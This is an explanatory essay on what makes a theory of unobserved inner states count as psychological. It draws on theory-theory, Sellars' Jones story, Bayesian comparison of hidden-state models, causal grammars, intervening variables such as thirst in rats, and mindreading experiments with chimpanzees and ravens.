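# What makes a theory of hidden states a psychological theory

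## The question and the ideas behind it

People explain one another's behaviour by states they cannot see. They might say that a neighbour crossed the road because she wanted to avoid the dog, or because she thought the shop was on the other side. Many philosophers and psychologists regard this habit as the use of a theory that explains visible behaviour by hidden causes. Many theories about other things also appeal to hidden causes. A doctor explains a fever by an infection, and a mechanic explains a stalled engine by a blockage in the fuel line. Philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists have not settled what distinguishes theories about minds from these other theories.

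An invented case illustrates the difficulty. A naturalist comes from a people who have no words for mind, wanting, fearing or believing. She spends a season watching a colony of small animals beside a lake. On some mornings an animal comes down to drink as soon as the sun is up. On others, with the same light and weather and the same hawks overhead, it stays in the trees until noon. Nothing she can see explains the difference, so she concludes that something inside the animal varies from day to day, which she calls H. When H is high, the animal stays in the trees.

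The naturalist has posited a hidden state, H, a condition that she does not observe but takes to be a cause of what she does observe. A reader might call H "fear", but the naturalist's notebook would look the same if H were a parasite that made the animals sensitive to bright light. Has she also arrived at a psychological theory? If not, what would she have to add?

### Folk psychology as a theory

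Folk psychology is the everyday understanding of people in terms of beliefs, desires, feelings and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, revised November 2025) lists "commonsense psychology", "naïve psychology" and "belief-desire psychology" among its other names. These names differ in scope, since some writers mean only the explanation of actions by beliefs and desires. This report uses "folk psychology" in the wider sense defined above.

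The view that folk psychology is a theory is called theory-theory. The philosopher Adam Morton introduced the name in 1980 to make the point that "folk psychology is a theory" is itself a theory, and not an obviously true one. Theory-theorists hold that people understand minds the way scientists understand everything else, by using general principles about unobserved causes. Someone who sees Mary pick up an umbrella infers that she expects rain and wants to stay dry, using a principle that links expectations and wants to actions. Few people could state this principle, and on many versions of the view they know it tacitly, as speakers know grammar. Theory-theorists also disagree about where the theory comes from. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, some think that children build it much as scientists build theories, revising it when predictions fail, while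 others think that it matures in an innate mental organ dedicated to understanding minds.

Some people doubt that our everyday understanding of minds is a theory at all. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg finds folk psychology "so simple and mind-numbingly obvious" that calling it a theory seems almost preposterous. Simulation theorists have a more developed alternative, on which a person uses her own mind as a model of someone else's. She imagines standing at Mary's door under a grey sky and notices what she would do. If they are right, ordinary people may understand each other without much of a theory. But the naturalist would still have one, and we could still ask what makes it psychological.

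The best-known account of how someone might arrive at the idea of minds by theorising is a story invented by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He imagined a community of ancestors who talk only about public things, such as objects and what people do and say. He called them Rylean, after Gilbert Ryle, who had argued that talk of the mind is largely talk of how people behave and tend to behave. A man named Jones notices that his neighbours act intelligently even when they say nothing aloud. He proposes that inner episodes, something like silent speech, occur in them and help cause what they do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, Jones models thoughts on spoken utterances, so he can cite a thought to explain an action just as he could already cite a remark. Sellars concluded that people's grasp of their own thoughts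 also begins with the theory rather than with introspection.

Jones and the naturalist each met behaviour that nothing visible explained, and each posited something inside to explain it. Yet few readers doubt that Jones has hit on thoughts, while most will hesitate to call H psychological. Part of the reason must be that Jones modelled inner episodes on remarks. A remark is about something, and one remark can follow from another. If inner episodes resemble remarks, they have both features, but nothing the naturalist recorded gives H either one. This difference is only a clue to what makes a theory psychological. Sellars chose the model for Jones, so the story cannot show that a theory built on some other model would fail to be psychological.

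The phrase "theory of mind" became common through research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, by which they meant that it attributes, or "imputes", mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe the states directly and because anyone who imputes them can use them to predict what others will do.

Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched four short videotapes of a human actor in a cage, trying to get bananas that were too high or too far beyond the bars to reach. The trainer held each tape on its last five seconds, gave her two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, and left the room while she chose. Sarah chose correctly 21 times out of 24. She made all three errors on one problem, in which the actor had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box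 before he could push it aside. Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah took the actor to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They granted that this experiment alone could not rule out the simpler explanation that she had merely completed familiar sequences of events.

The two reasons for speaking of a "theory" are not specific to minds. Nobody can observe a magnetic field directly, and sailors use one to predict where a compass needle will point. H meets both conditions too. In Premack and Woodruff's definition, only the words "mental states" make the theory one of *mind*, and they explained those words with examples from our own species: purpose, knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing, pretending, liking. Those examples were enough for their experiments, but the naturalist can't use them to decide whether H belongs on the list.

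The encyclopedia entry on folk psychology comes closer to a general answer in its account of mindreading, the ability to attribute mental states. At a minimum, a mindreader attributes attitudes such as belief and desire, attributes contents to them (what they represent as being so, or as wanted), and appreciates how the attitudes fit together. The naturalist could check for the second and third requirements, but the first assumes that she can already tell which states are mental. The entry also allows weaker versions of all three, and does not specify how weak they can be before the ability no longer counts as mindreading.

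### Framework theories and specific theories

Two people can both explain behaviour psychologically and still hold different theories. Show a three-year-old a sweet box, let her see that it holds a pencil, and ask what a friend waiting outside the room will expect to find in it. Three-year-olds tend to answer that the friend will expect a pencil. Adults answer that the friend will expect sweets. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, treat the child and the adult as holders of two distinct theories of mind. The child's theory has room for people who want things and know things. The adult's also has room for people who think things that are not so. (That this is why three-year-olds give the wrong answer is something the paper stipulates for the sake of the example.)

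In psychologists' terms, the child and the adult share a framework theory but hold different specific theories. A framework theory is a general theory of what kinds of things and causes a domain contains, and it limits which more detailed theories, called specific theories, anyone can form in that domain. Chandra and colleagues take the distinction from Wellman and Gelman's *Cognitive development* (1992), a review of research on naive theories in different domains. In the case of the sweet box, the framework theory is that people act as they do because of wants and other states inside them. The specific theories differ over whether those states can include a mistaken belief. When the child adopts the adult's view, her predictions change, but she still explains people psychologically, as she did before.

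Physics has the same two levels. Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder studied how children's concepts of weight, density and volume change as they grow. According to the summary by Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev (2016), children pass through a series of theories within one framework theory of matter, so a four-year-old, an eight-year-old and a fifteen-year-old hold different theories of the same subject. A theory can also be wrong and still be about the same subject. Many adults think a moving ball carries a force inside it that gradually runs out, an idea that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likens to the Aristotelian theory of impetus. Newton's laws contradict this idea, but it is still a theory of physics because it is about solid objects and what keeps them moving.

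Chandra and colleagues illustrate the levels with a programming language called memo, whose commands include "knows", "wants" and "thinks". A memo program models one situation, such as this friend with this box. The language as a whole corresponds to a specific theory, because it determines which models a programmer can write. If you remove "thinks", nobody can write a model in which the friend is mistaken. The nearest available program gives the friend direct knowledge of what is in the box, and it yields the three-year-old's prediction. A framework theory would then correspond to a language for building languages like memo. With such a language, researchers could answer the naturalist by checking whether the framework permits a given theory, which would determine whether it is a theory of mind. Chandra and colleagues say they have not yet worked this part out.

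Without it, one can still tell the naturalist that her theory is psychological if it falls within the framework theory of psychology. This is true, but it mostly replaces her question with the question of what that framework covers. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, anyone who uses intuitive psychology is committed to the existence of beliefs and desires, much as anyone who uses intuitive mechanics is committed to bounded solid objects. H is not obviously a belief or a desire, and she wanted to know whether the framework has room for anything else. Its borders are uncertain even for familiar states. Chandra and colleagues leave open whether hunger, pain, memory and personality belong to the theory of mind, or whether some of them belong to an intuitive biology or sociology. The human framework may not be a fixed standard either. Gopnik and Wellman, in *Reconstructing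 constructivism*, argue that children learn framework theories as well as specific ones. If so, a learner with different evidence might end up with a framework that only partly resembles ours.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a theory is psychological is a separate question from whether the things it describes have minds and whether the person using it has the concept of a mind. The answer to any one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no.

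In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of simple geometric shapes moving about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that viewers almost invariably described the shapes as agents with motives and purposes. The shapes had no minds, so these descriptions were false, but they were still psychological. Conversely, an engineer who calculates how far a crash will throw a passenger is describing someone with a mind but using no psychology. Eliminative materialists argue that folk psychology is so defective a theory that beliefs and desires will be rejected as unreal, as phlogiston was, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Even if the eliminativists are right, folk psychology is still a psychological theory, though a false one, just as the phlogiston theory was a false chemical theory.

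Premack and Woodruff's question was about the theory's user, Sarah. They asked whether she imputed mental states at all, and put off asking whether her theory was accurate or complete. They also described an animal with "a theory of mind restricted to purpose", which infers what others want but not what they know. Such an animal would have at most a small part of the human concept of a mind, but its theory might still count as psychological. A doctor has the whole concept, but that doesn't make her theory of infection psychological.

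The naturalist's lack of a word for "mind" does not settle whether her theory is psychological. Even if her animals have rich mental lives, that does not settle it either, because H could still be a parasite.

The contrast between "folk" and "scientific" psychology is a separate matter. Some critics complain that researchers who credit animals with beliefs are only doing folk psychology in a laboratory, because the vocabulary comes from common sense. Hochstein, in *When does ‘Folk Psychology’ Count as Folk Psychological?*, replies that "time", "space" and "motion" also come from common sense, and no one concludes that modern physics is folk physics. In his view, a use of "belief" is scientific when scientific theory and experiment inform it, even if the word comes from common sense. So "folk" describes how people arrive at a theory and maintain it, not what the theory is about. Folk theories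 of motion exist, as do scientific theories of belief.

The naturalist's theory might have to meet several conditions before it counts as psychological. Its hidden state may have to do more than restate the behaviour. Each animal may need its own state, rather than a single state governing the whole colony and making it a "hive mind". There may have to be several states that combine when an animal chooses, which a single on/off switch could not do. It may also matter that the states can be wrong about the world, that positing them is useful, and that they have the right place in a whole theory connecting situations, states and actions.

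## How a hidden state is inferred from behaviour

All these conditions apply to a hidden state that someone has already posited. The naturalist may have posited H too soon, since her animals could simply be erratic. To find out whether their behaviour supports H, she has to compare a theory that includes H with one that doesn't.

Theory-theorists were slow to explain how anyone makes such a comparison. Glymour (2000), who was on their side, complained in *Android Epistemology for Babies* that they gave no hint of the procedure that would take a child from observations to a theory. He described a machine to show what they needed to rule out. The machine prints E = mc after its first hundred observations, E = mc³ after the second hundred, and E = mc² from then on. It ends up with the right equation, but it would have printed the same sequence in a world where a different equation held. A learner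 who infers a theory from data would have reached a different theory from different data. Much of the later work uses the mathematics of probability to describe such a learner.

### Two theories of one creature

A creature simpler than the animals beside the lake is offered food four times a day, and each time it either approaches or refuses. On the first theory, it approaches with probability 0.5 each time, independently of its other responses. On the second, a hidden state H is either on or off for the whole day, with an equal chance of each, and the creature approaches with probability 0.9 each time when H is on and 0.1 when H is off.

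Both theories predict that the creature will approach half the time in the long run, so a learner who only counted approaches could never tell them apart. They differ in how the approaches cluster. The coin theory predicts that the creature will do the same thing all day on about one day in eight, while the hidden-state theory predicts this on about two days in three.

Suppose that today it approaches all four times. On the coin theory, the probability of this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0625. On the hidden-state theory, the probability is 0.9⁴, or 0.6561, if H was on, and 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, if H was off. H was equally likely to be on or off, so the overall probability is the average of the two, 0.328. A theory's likelihood is the probability of what the learner observed if the theory is true. Here the ratio of the likelihoods is about 5 to 1 in favour of the hidden state.

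Suppose that tomorrow the creature approaches, refuses, refuses and approaches. The coin theory gives this sequence a probability of 0.0625, as it does every sequence of four responses. On the hidden-state theory, two of the four responses went against that day's state, whichever it was, so the probability is 0.9² × 0.1², or 0.0081. This sequence therefore favours the coin theory by about 8 to 1.

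| The day's behaviour, in a given order | Coin theory | Hidden-state theory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four responses the same | 0.0625 | 0.3281 | 5.2 to 1 for H |
| Three the same, one different | 0.0625 | 0.0369 | 1.7 to 1 against H |
| Two approaches, two refusals | 0.0625 | 0.0081 | 7.7 to 1 against H |

The learner may also have had reasons to prefer one theory before she watched anything. The probability she gives a theory at that stage is its prior, and Bayes' rule combines priors with likelihoods. With T1 for the coin theory, T2 for the hidden-state theory and D for the data, it reads:

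P(T2 | D) / P(T1 | D) = P(T2) / P(T1) × P(D | T2) / P(D | T1)

Suppose she dislikes positing things she can't see, and starts out thinking the coin theory ten times as probable as H. She then watches the creature for a week. On five days it does the same thing all day, on one day it makes a single exception, and on one day it splits evenly between the two options. The ratios for separate days multiply, and together they favour H by about 300 to 1. Since her initial odds were 10 to 1 against H, she ends up at about 30 to 1 in favour.

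On one of the uniform days, both theories give an approach a probability of 0.5 before the first feeding. Once the creature has approached, someone who accepts the hidden-state theory thinks that H is probably on, and raises the probability of a second approach to 0.82. Further approaches raise it to 0.89 and then 0.90. Someone who accepts the coin theory stays at 0.5 throughout. The morning's behaviour is evidence about the afternoon's only on the hidden-state theory.

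### The price of positing one

After a day of four approaches, the learner should credit her theory with 0.328 rather than 0.656, even if it seems obvious that H was on. Her theory did not predict that H would be on that day, so she has to average the figures for H on and H off, and the average is only half the higher figure. Any theory that leaves something open scores lower for the same reason.

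Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols (2018), in *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People*, use a coin that lands heads four times in ten to illustrate how Bayesian inference penalises flexible hypotheses. The hypothesis that the coin is fair gives this result a probability of 0.21. A more flexible hypothesis allows the chance of heads to be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8, all equally probable. A chance of 0.4 fits the result better than a fair coin does, giving it a probability of 0.25, but most of the other values fit badly, and the average over all eight is 0.11. The result therefore favours the fair coin by nearly two to one, even though the flexible hypothesis includes the best-fitting value. The penalty comes from the averaging, so there is no need to add a separate rule in favour of simplicity.

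The same thing happens with the creature if the learner is vague about what H does. She might think the chance of an approach when H is on is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, and the chance when H is off is one minus that. A day of four approaches then favours the hidden state by only about 2.5 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 under the precise theory. An evenly split day also counts less against the vague theory than against the precise one, at about 1.6 to 1. A learner with a vague enough theory will seldom meet a day that counts heavily against it, but she will also wait longer for good evidence that the hidden state exists.

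People seem to reason roughly in this way. In their first experiment, Blanchard and colleagues asked 178 people to imagine finding a frog-like mother and two young on another planet, each with two red spots. The young always inherit their mother's number of spots. The family might be "velmos", a quarter of which have two spots, or "zorgits". One group read that zorgits always have two spots, another that they have between one and four, and a third that they have between one and a hundred. On a six-point scale, where six was the strongest preference for zorgits, average ratings fell from 4.62 to 3.95 to 2.55 as the range widened. Only eleven people mentioned anything like flexibility when they explained their choice. A second experiment, with numbers too awkward for mental arithmetic, had much the same result.

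People tend to favour simpler explanations even when doing so doesn't help them. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* reports experiments in which people judged which of two shapes a scattered sample had come from. They kept favouring the simpler shape even when the task called for the nearer one. So the naturalist's readers may resist H partly because they generally prefer simple explanations, and she can counter that preference with enough days of clustered behaviour.

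### Why one causal graph is not enough

A likelihood ratio compares only the theories that someone has thought of. A third theory is that the creature has no hidden state. Its first response of the day is a coin toss, and each later response repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. This theory gives four approaches a probability of 0.36, slightly higher than H does.

The difference between the habit theory and the hidden-state theory is easiest to see in a causal graph, where nodes stand for variables and arrows run from causes to effects. The hidden-state theory has arrows from H to each of the four responses. The habit theory has no H, and its arrows run from each response to the next. *Theory-Based Causal Induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2009) follows the standard treatment, in which the arrows also determine what happens when someone intervenes. Forcing a variable to take a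 value cuts the arrows that lead into it. The learner can therefore test the theories by carrying the creature to the food at the first feeding. If the habit theory is right, the creature will probably approach by itself at the second. If H is the cause, carrying the creature does not change H, and the chance that it approaches at the second feeding stays at 0.5.

Even if H survives this test too, the graph is still a theory of one creature with four feedings a day. A fifth feeding would need another node, and a second creature would need several. The same problem arises on a larger scale in psychology. Some models of how people understand minds are graphs in which a belief and a desire cause an action. Noah Goodman and colleagues built one in 2006 to model how children come to understand false beliefs. Chandra and colleagues object that a graph general enough to express how beliefs and desires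 lead to action lacks the nodes needed to reason about a particular situation, such as two people looking for each other, while a graph with those nodes is a model of that situation only. They compare such a specific graph to a circuit diagram, which is an application of the theory of electromagnetism and could not be the theory itself.

The graphs of many situations share a set of rules for drawing them. Tenenbaum, Griffiths and Niyogi (2007), in *Intuitive Theories as Grammars for Causal Inference*, compare these rules to the grammar of a language. English grammar determines which strings of words are sentences, though no single sentence could express that grammar. A causal grammar specifies the kinds of node and which kinds may affect which. A simple one for psychology might have belief, desire and action nodes, with the rule that beliefs and desires cause actions. A learner using this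 grammar can draw any number of graphs, including one in which one belief and two desires lead to three actions, but none in which an action directly causes a belief.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum connect this to the distinction between framework and specific theories. The graph of a particular system is like a specific theory, and the rules for drawing graphs are like a framework theory. They grant, though, that their examples are far less abstract than what psychologists usually mean by a framework theory. Their rules specify the kinds of thing in the domain, which causal links between them are plausible, and the form those links take, such as whether several causes act independently. In one of their examples, chemicals may switch on genes. With one chemical and one gene, there are two possible graphs, one with an arrow and one without. With two of each, there are four possible arrows and therefore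 sixteen graphs. If every possible arrow has the same probability p of being real, the rules also fix the prior of each graph. In the case with four possible arrows, a graph with one arrow has prior p(1 − p)³.

A learner's priors can come from a theory the learner already holds. In 1695, Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths about 76 years apart. Under Newton's physics, he had only two explanations to consider, either three comets on open curves or one comet on a closed ellipse. He concluded that it was one comet because the paths were so similar and the intervals so regular.

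A causal grammar can even lead someone to posit a new hidden state. *Learning Causal Laws* (Tenenbaum and Niyogi, 2003) gives the example of a grammar for illness, in which risky behaviours cause diseases and diseases cause symptoms. A woman with this grammar discovers that factory workers often have chest pain. Her grammar does not allow behaviours to cause symptoms directly, so she looks for a disease that could link the two. She first tries diseases she knows, such as bronchitis. If they all conflict with other things she knows, she infers a disease that nobody has yet observed. Someone else might draw a causal graph with the same nodes but place the arrows without regard to whether each node is a behaviour, a disease or a symptom. Tenenbaum and Niyogi would say that this person lacks the concept of disease, at least in its causal sense, rather than merely having different beliefs about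 particular diseases.

### How a learner could acquire the grammar

The grammar need not be innate. Tenenbaum and Niyogi gave eleven people a set of identical-looking blocks on a computer screen. The blocks belonged to two classes, and every block in the first class lit up every block in the second when they touched. The experimenters never mentioned classes. After playing with three blocks, people explained how they worked by describing particular pairs. By the end, when there were about twenty blocks on the screen, nine of the eleven wrote about groups, classes or "lighter-uppers". By then they could also judge a new block from a single touch. In the last round, after seeing a new block light up one old block, they raised their rating of the chance that it would light up another from 5.1 to 8.7 out of 10.

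People had to work out the law and the two classes together, because stating the law requires knowing the classes, and sorting the blocks into classes requires knowing the law. Tenenbaum and Niyogi explain this with the same comparison of likelihoods, now made between grammars. If a grammar gives equal probability to every network of blocks it permits, then the more networks it permits, the less probable it makes the one on the screen. For three blocks, the true grammar permits 7 networks. A looser grammar, in which a first-class block may or may not light up a given second-class block, permits 13, and one in which any block may light up any other permits 64. These differences are small, so three blocks are poor evidence. With twelve blocks, about where people's accuracy levelled off, the observed network is more than ten billion times as probable under the true grammar as under either of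 the others.

This calculation compares three grammars that the experimenters chose, but a child would have to find the right one among indefinitely many. Ullman (2015), in *On the Nature and Origin of Intuitive Theories*, models this process as a random search. The learner changes one piece of a theory at a time and accepts or rejects each change depending on how well the new version does. In one run on simple magnetism, the simulated learner first grouped magnets with objects that magnets attract but that are not magnets themselves. It then dropped an unnecessary law and later arrived at the correct theory.

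One might expect the abstract level to come last, after the learner has worked out many particular cases. It often comes early. Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, simulated a learner who had to discover both the general principles of causation and the workings of several particular systems, and the right general principles often became available first. They call this the blessing of abstraction. Evidence from every system bears on the general principles, while each system's own graph has only its own evidence. The general level then speeds up the rest. Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2010) describe a learner who builds a causal model for each object along with a schema of what the models have in common, and who therefore needs less evidence about the next object. In the same way, the naturalist could become confident that her animals have some state that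 lasts all day before she could say which state any one of them was in. (Grammars of graphs have a limit of their own. They cannot represent one person reasoning about another's reasoning, which is part of why Chandra and colleagues turned to programming languages.)

### The same sums under another name

After the creature's week of feedings, the learner's odds were 30 to 1 in favour of H. She calculated them without specifying what H was. Every number stays the same if she replaces "H is on" with "hungry", "infected" (for an infection that drives the creature to eat) or "battery charged" (for a creature that turns out to be a machine).

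In an experiment that Laura Schulz and Alison Gopnik published in 2004, some children did a biological task, working out which flowers made a toy monkey sneeze, and others did a psychological one, working out which animals scared a toy rabbit. In one version, the first two candidates had no effect alone, but the third did, and so did all three together. The third was picked out as the cause by 78 per cent of the children in the biological task and 67 per cent in the psychological task. In another version, each candidate had the effect alone, and 89 and 83 per cent respectively named all three. Griffiths and Tenenbaum wrote out a theory for each task. The two theories have the same structure, with "flower" in one where the other has "beast" and "sneezes" where the other has "scared", so a learner who uses either will draw the same conclusions from the same pattern of events.

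Whole grammars can be relabelled too. If we take the grammar for illness and replace behaviours with things an animal has seen, diseases with states inside the animal, and symptoms with what it does, the result has the same arrows but looks like the beginnings of a psychology.

Names do affect inference, because people have expectations about what causes what. Schulz and Gopnik asked other children what might make a person giggle, and before seeing any evidence they all chose silly faces over a switch. In a later experiment, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues told preschoolers about a rabbit that was scared, ate something and then got a tummy ache. Most blamed the food. When the story covered a week in which the rabbit was scared every day but always ate different food, more of them blamed the fright, though fewer than a Bayesian model predicted. So our learner may give H a different prior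 if she calls it "infected" than if she calls it "hungry", and end up with different odds.

But those expectations come from what she already knows about infection and hunger, not from the week of feedings. She could use that knowledge by giving the creature a large meal before dawn, which should relieve hunger but not affect an infection. If the meal turned H off, she would have good reason to call H hunger. She would still have to decide whether hunger belongs to psychology or to biology, and another week of feedings would not help her decide.

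## When a rule about behaviour becomes a theory of hidden states

In the case of the creature offered food, H explained only one kind of behaviour, and the learner knew of nothing that turned it on. H did slightly more than restate the behaviour, since it connected the morning's response with the afternoon's. But a sceptic could still treat "H is on" as shorthand for "this is one of its approaching days". A hidden state is harder to dismiss in this way when several different things cause it and it leads to several kinds of behaviour.

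Andrew Whiten, a psychologist who studies apes, proposed in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* (1996) that the change happens when the observer uses an intervening variable, a single hidden state through which several kinds of situation affect several kinds of behaviour. He objected to the usual question of whether an infant or an animal is reading minds or only reading behaviour. Nobody can see another's mind, he argued, so a mindreader has only behaviour and its surroundings to go on, and mindreading must be a special form of behaviour-reading.

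### Nine links or six

The classic example of an intervening variable is thirst in laboratory rats. A rat becomes thirsty if it goes a night without water, eats dry food or receives an injection of salt solution. A thirsty rat presses a lever faster to get water, drinks more of it, and tolerates more bitter quinine in it. An observer who uses only behaviour rules, which link situations directly to behaviour, needs nine rules, one for the effect of each treatment on each behaviour. If she posits thirst, she needs only six links, three from the treatments to thirst and three from thirst to the behaviours.

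Positing a hidden state reduces the number of links an observer needs by more as the number of causes and effects grows. With two of each, she needs four links with or without a hidden state. With ten of each, she needs a hundred links to connect every cause directly to every effect, but only twenty to connect them through a hidden state.

Positing thirst also commits her to a pattern. Suppose that a night without water adds two units of thirst, dry food adds one, and the injection adds three. Suppose also that each unit makes the rat press the lever four more times a minute, drink five more millilitres, and accept quinine one step higher on a scale of bitterness. These invented numbers give the following effects:

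| Treatment | Extra lever presses a minute | Extra water drunk (ml) | Extra steps of bitterness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night without water | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Dry food | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Salt injection | 12 | 15 | 3 |

Each row is a multiple of the others, so the other four cells can be worked out from the top row and the first column of numbers. The observer therefore has to learn only five numbers from her rats. With behaviour rules she has to learn all nine, because any nine numbers would be possible. If salt made rats press the lever faster but drink less, she could add that to her rules, but thirst alone would not explain it.

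On this model, a night without water followed by dry food adds three units of thirst, and so does the injection. Rats given either treatment should therefore behave alike on all three measures. Once the observer knows how thirsty a rat is, she learns nothing more about its behaviour from how it became thirsty. Rats treated identically may still differ in thirst, perhaps because one ran about more. If that rat presses the lever faster than the others, it should also drink more and accept more quinine. An observer with only nine separate rules would have no reason to expect these differences to occur together.

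The hidden state is most useful when the observer meets a new condition. Suppose she finds that rats in a hot room press the lever faster. If she thinks the heat has made them thirsty, she can predict that they will also drink more and accept more quinine in their water. If she had only rules about behaviour, she would have to test each effect separately.

### Food that a rival has not seen

In the animal experiments, the observer whose theory is in question is itself an animal. A chimpanzee watching a rival might have an intervening variable for what the rival has seen, or a collection of behaviour rules. Researchers can infer which it has only from the chimpanzee's behaviour.

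Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, put a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one in cages on either side of a third cage. Dominant chimpanzees take whatever food they can find, so a subordinate does best to go for food that its rival doesn't know about. The experimenters placed a piece of fruit behind one of two cloth bags in the middle cage, on the subordinate's side. The subordinate always watched, and could see whether the dominant was watching too. In "uninformed" trials, the dominant's door stayed closed. In "misinformed" trials, the dominant saw the fruit go behind one bag, but the experimenters closed its door before moving the fruit to the other. In control trials, the dominant saw everything. Once the fruit was in its final place, the experimenters kept the dominant's door closed in every trial until the subordinate had entered the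 middle cage, so the subordinate always faced the same scene when it had to choose.

Nine subordinates took part. Eight got a larger share of the fruit in uninformed trials, when the dominant had not seen the fruit hidden, than in the matching controls, and the ninth got the same share in both. The comparison for misinformed trials came out the same way. In another experiment, the experimenters sometimes replaced the dominant that had watched with one that had not. Seven of the eight subordinates tested got more fruit against the newcomer than against the dominant that had watched, and the eighth did equally well against both.

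The subordinates did less well when there were two pieces of fruit and the dominant had seen only one of them being hidden. They showed no preference for the piece the dominant had not seen. Hare and colleagues attributed this to the change in the competition rather than to a failure of understanding.

In misinformed trials the dominant had also watched the fruit go behind a bag, yet the subordinates got more than in the controls. This suggests that the dominant wasn't simply frightening them away from the food by staring at it. Heyes (2014) raises other doubts in *Animal mindreading*: another laboratory had difficulty reproducing results with this method, and a dominant that knows where the food is may simply reach it faster. Speed could explain why the subordinates got less fruit from informed rivals. It less naturally explains why they stayed in their own cages more often when the dominant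 had watched the fruit being hidden than when the dominant's door had been closed throughout, since they made that choice before the dominant could move.

### A rule to match every result

The psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk proposed that a chimpanzee could succeed in these experiments with a rule about behaviour. The chimpanzee might expect a rival to go for food only if the rival was present and facing the right way when the food was hidden. Butterfill, in the lecture notes *Social Cognition*, points out that this rule fails in misinformed trials, because the dominant was present and facing the food when the experimenters first hid it. The rule gives the right answer once it is changed to refer to the last time the food arrived at its present place.

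The philosopher Robert Lurz calls the general difficulty the "logical problem". An animal that attributes a mental state to a rival must do so on the basis of something observable. Another animal could predict the rival's behaviour directly from the same observable thing, without attributing a mental state. Every mindreading hypothesis therefore has a behaviour-reading counterpart that predicts the same behaviour. Bennett made a similar point in *Thoughts about Thoughts* about primates that keep things out of each other's view. They may need only a physical notion of a line of sight, based on nearness and the absence of obstacles.

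In *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, Borg (2018) gives the example of Jill, who is in running clothes, red-faced and out of breath, and is filling a glass from the tap. One onlooker infers that she is thirsty and predicts that she will drink. Another makes the same prediction from how she looks and what she is doing, without inferring that she is thirsty.

So far, the argument shows only that the experiments fit both hypotheses. To conclude that animals do not read minds, a sceptic also needs the principle that we should not credit a creature with reasoning about mental states if a lower-level explanation will do. Borg notes that this principle of parsimony could also apply to infants, and to adults whenever they deal with each other without putting their reasons into words. Povinelli does not extend it to these cases. But if the argument would also imply that adults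 do not read minds in most of their daily lives, the principle may be at fault rather than the evidence about chimpanzees.

Lurz is right that anyone can write a set of rules to match a given set of predictions, but this doesn't explain how an animal could have acquired those rules. In the hot room, the observer with a theory of thirst could predict how much quinine the rats would accept before testing it, while an observer who had to learn each rule from experience could not. Researchers have therefore looked for situations so unfamiliar that an animal has had no chance to learn the relevant rule.

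### Peepholes, goggles and barriers

Heyes proposed such a test in 1998. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same except for their colour, and finds that it can see through the red pair but not the blue pair. It then meets people wearing the goggles. It has never watched anyone act in them, but if it understands seeing, it can work out who can see.

In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) used peepholes instead of goggles. Ravens hide food and steal what others hide. When another raven is watching, they finish hiding their food sooner and return less often to improve the hiding place. The experimenters taught each bird to watch through a peephole as a person hid cheese in the next room, and then to go and find it. In the test, the raven had food to hide, with the windows between the rooms covered and one peephole open.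 A loudspeaker in the empty room next door played the sounds of another raven.

One raven was afraid of the peepholes and took no part in the test. The other nine all finished hiding their food sooner than they had with the windows and peepholes closed. As a group, they also returned less often to improve their hiding places. Their behaviour did not differ significantly from when a window was open, although the difference in speed was fairly close to significance (p = 0.08).

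Bugnyar and colleagues argue that the ravens meet Whiten's criterion. An open window and an open peephole look very different, and hiding food quickly is a different behaviour from staying away from it afterwards. Yet the birds connected them, although they had never hidden food near an open peephole. One weakness is that the test used recorded sounds while the comparison trials used live ravens, so the recording might have sounded odd and unsettled the birds. Bugnyar and colleagues reply that the birds went back to look at their hidden food as often as usual, and only refrained from touching it. The ravens' understanding of seeing also had limits. Only part of the room was visible through the peephole, but they did not reliably hide their food in the other part. On average they made 2.78 caches out of view and 1.78 in view, and the difference was not significant.

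Results with other animals are mixed. In *The goggles experiment*, by Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, chimpanzees learned that one lid was see-through and another opaque, although both later looked opaque from where they sat. When they then had to steal food from a person who would take it away if she saw them coming, they tended to reach for the box with the opaque lid. *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), by Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, found that whether apes had been able to see through a barrier affected where they expected a man behind it to search. Dogs did not pass a similar test, according to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024).

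Even an animal that passes such a test might not be thinking about what others see. Emery and Clayton (2016) suggest in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* that the ravens may be simulating other minds rather than theorising about them. Butterfill suggests that a raven may learn from its own thefts only what an open peephole makes possible, and might then treat food near one as exposed. Exposure would still be an intervening variable, since windows and peepholes would both cause it and it would affect both how fast the raven hides food and how often it returns. But it would be a condition of the food rather than of anyone's mind.

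### An ignorant partner

In most of these experiments, an animal has to avoid a rival that knows something. It could succeed by tracking what the rival is aware of and expecting nothing in particular when the rival is unaware. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) examines whether apes also recognise ignorance.

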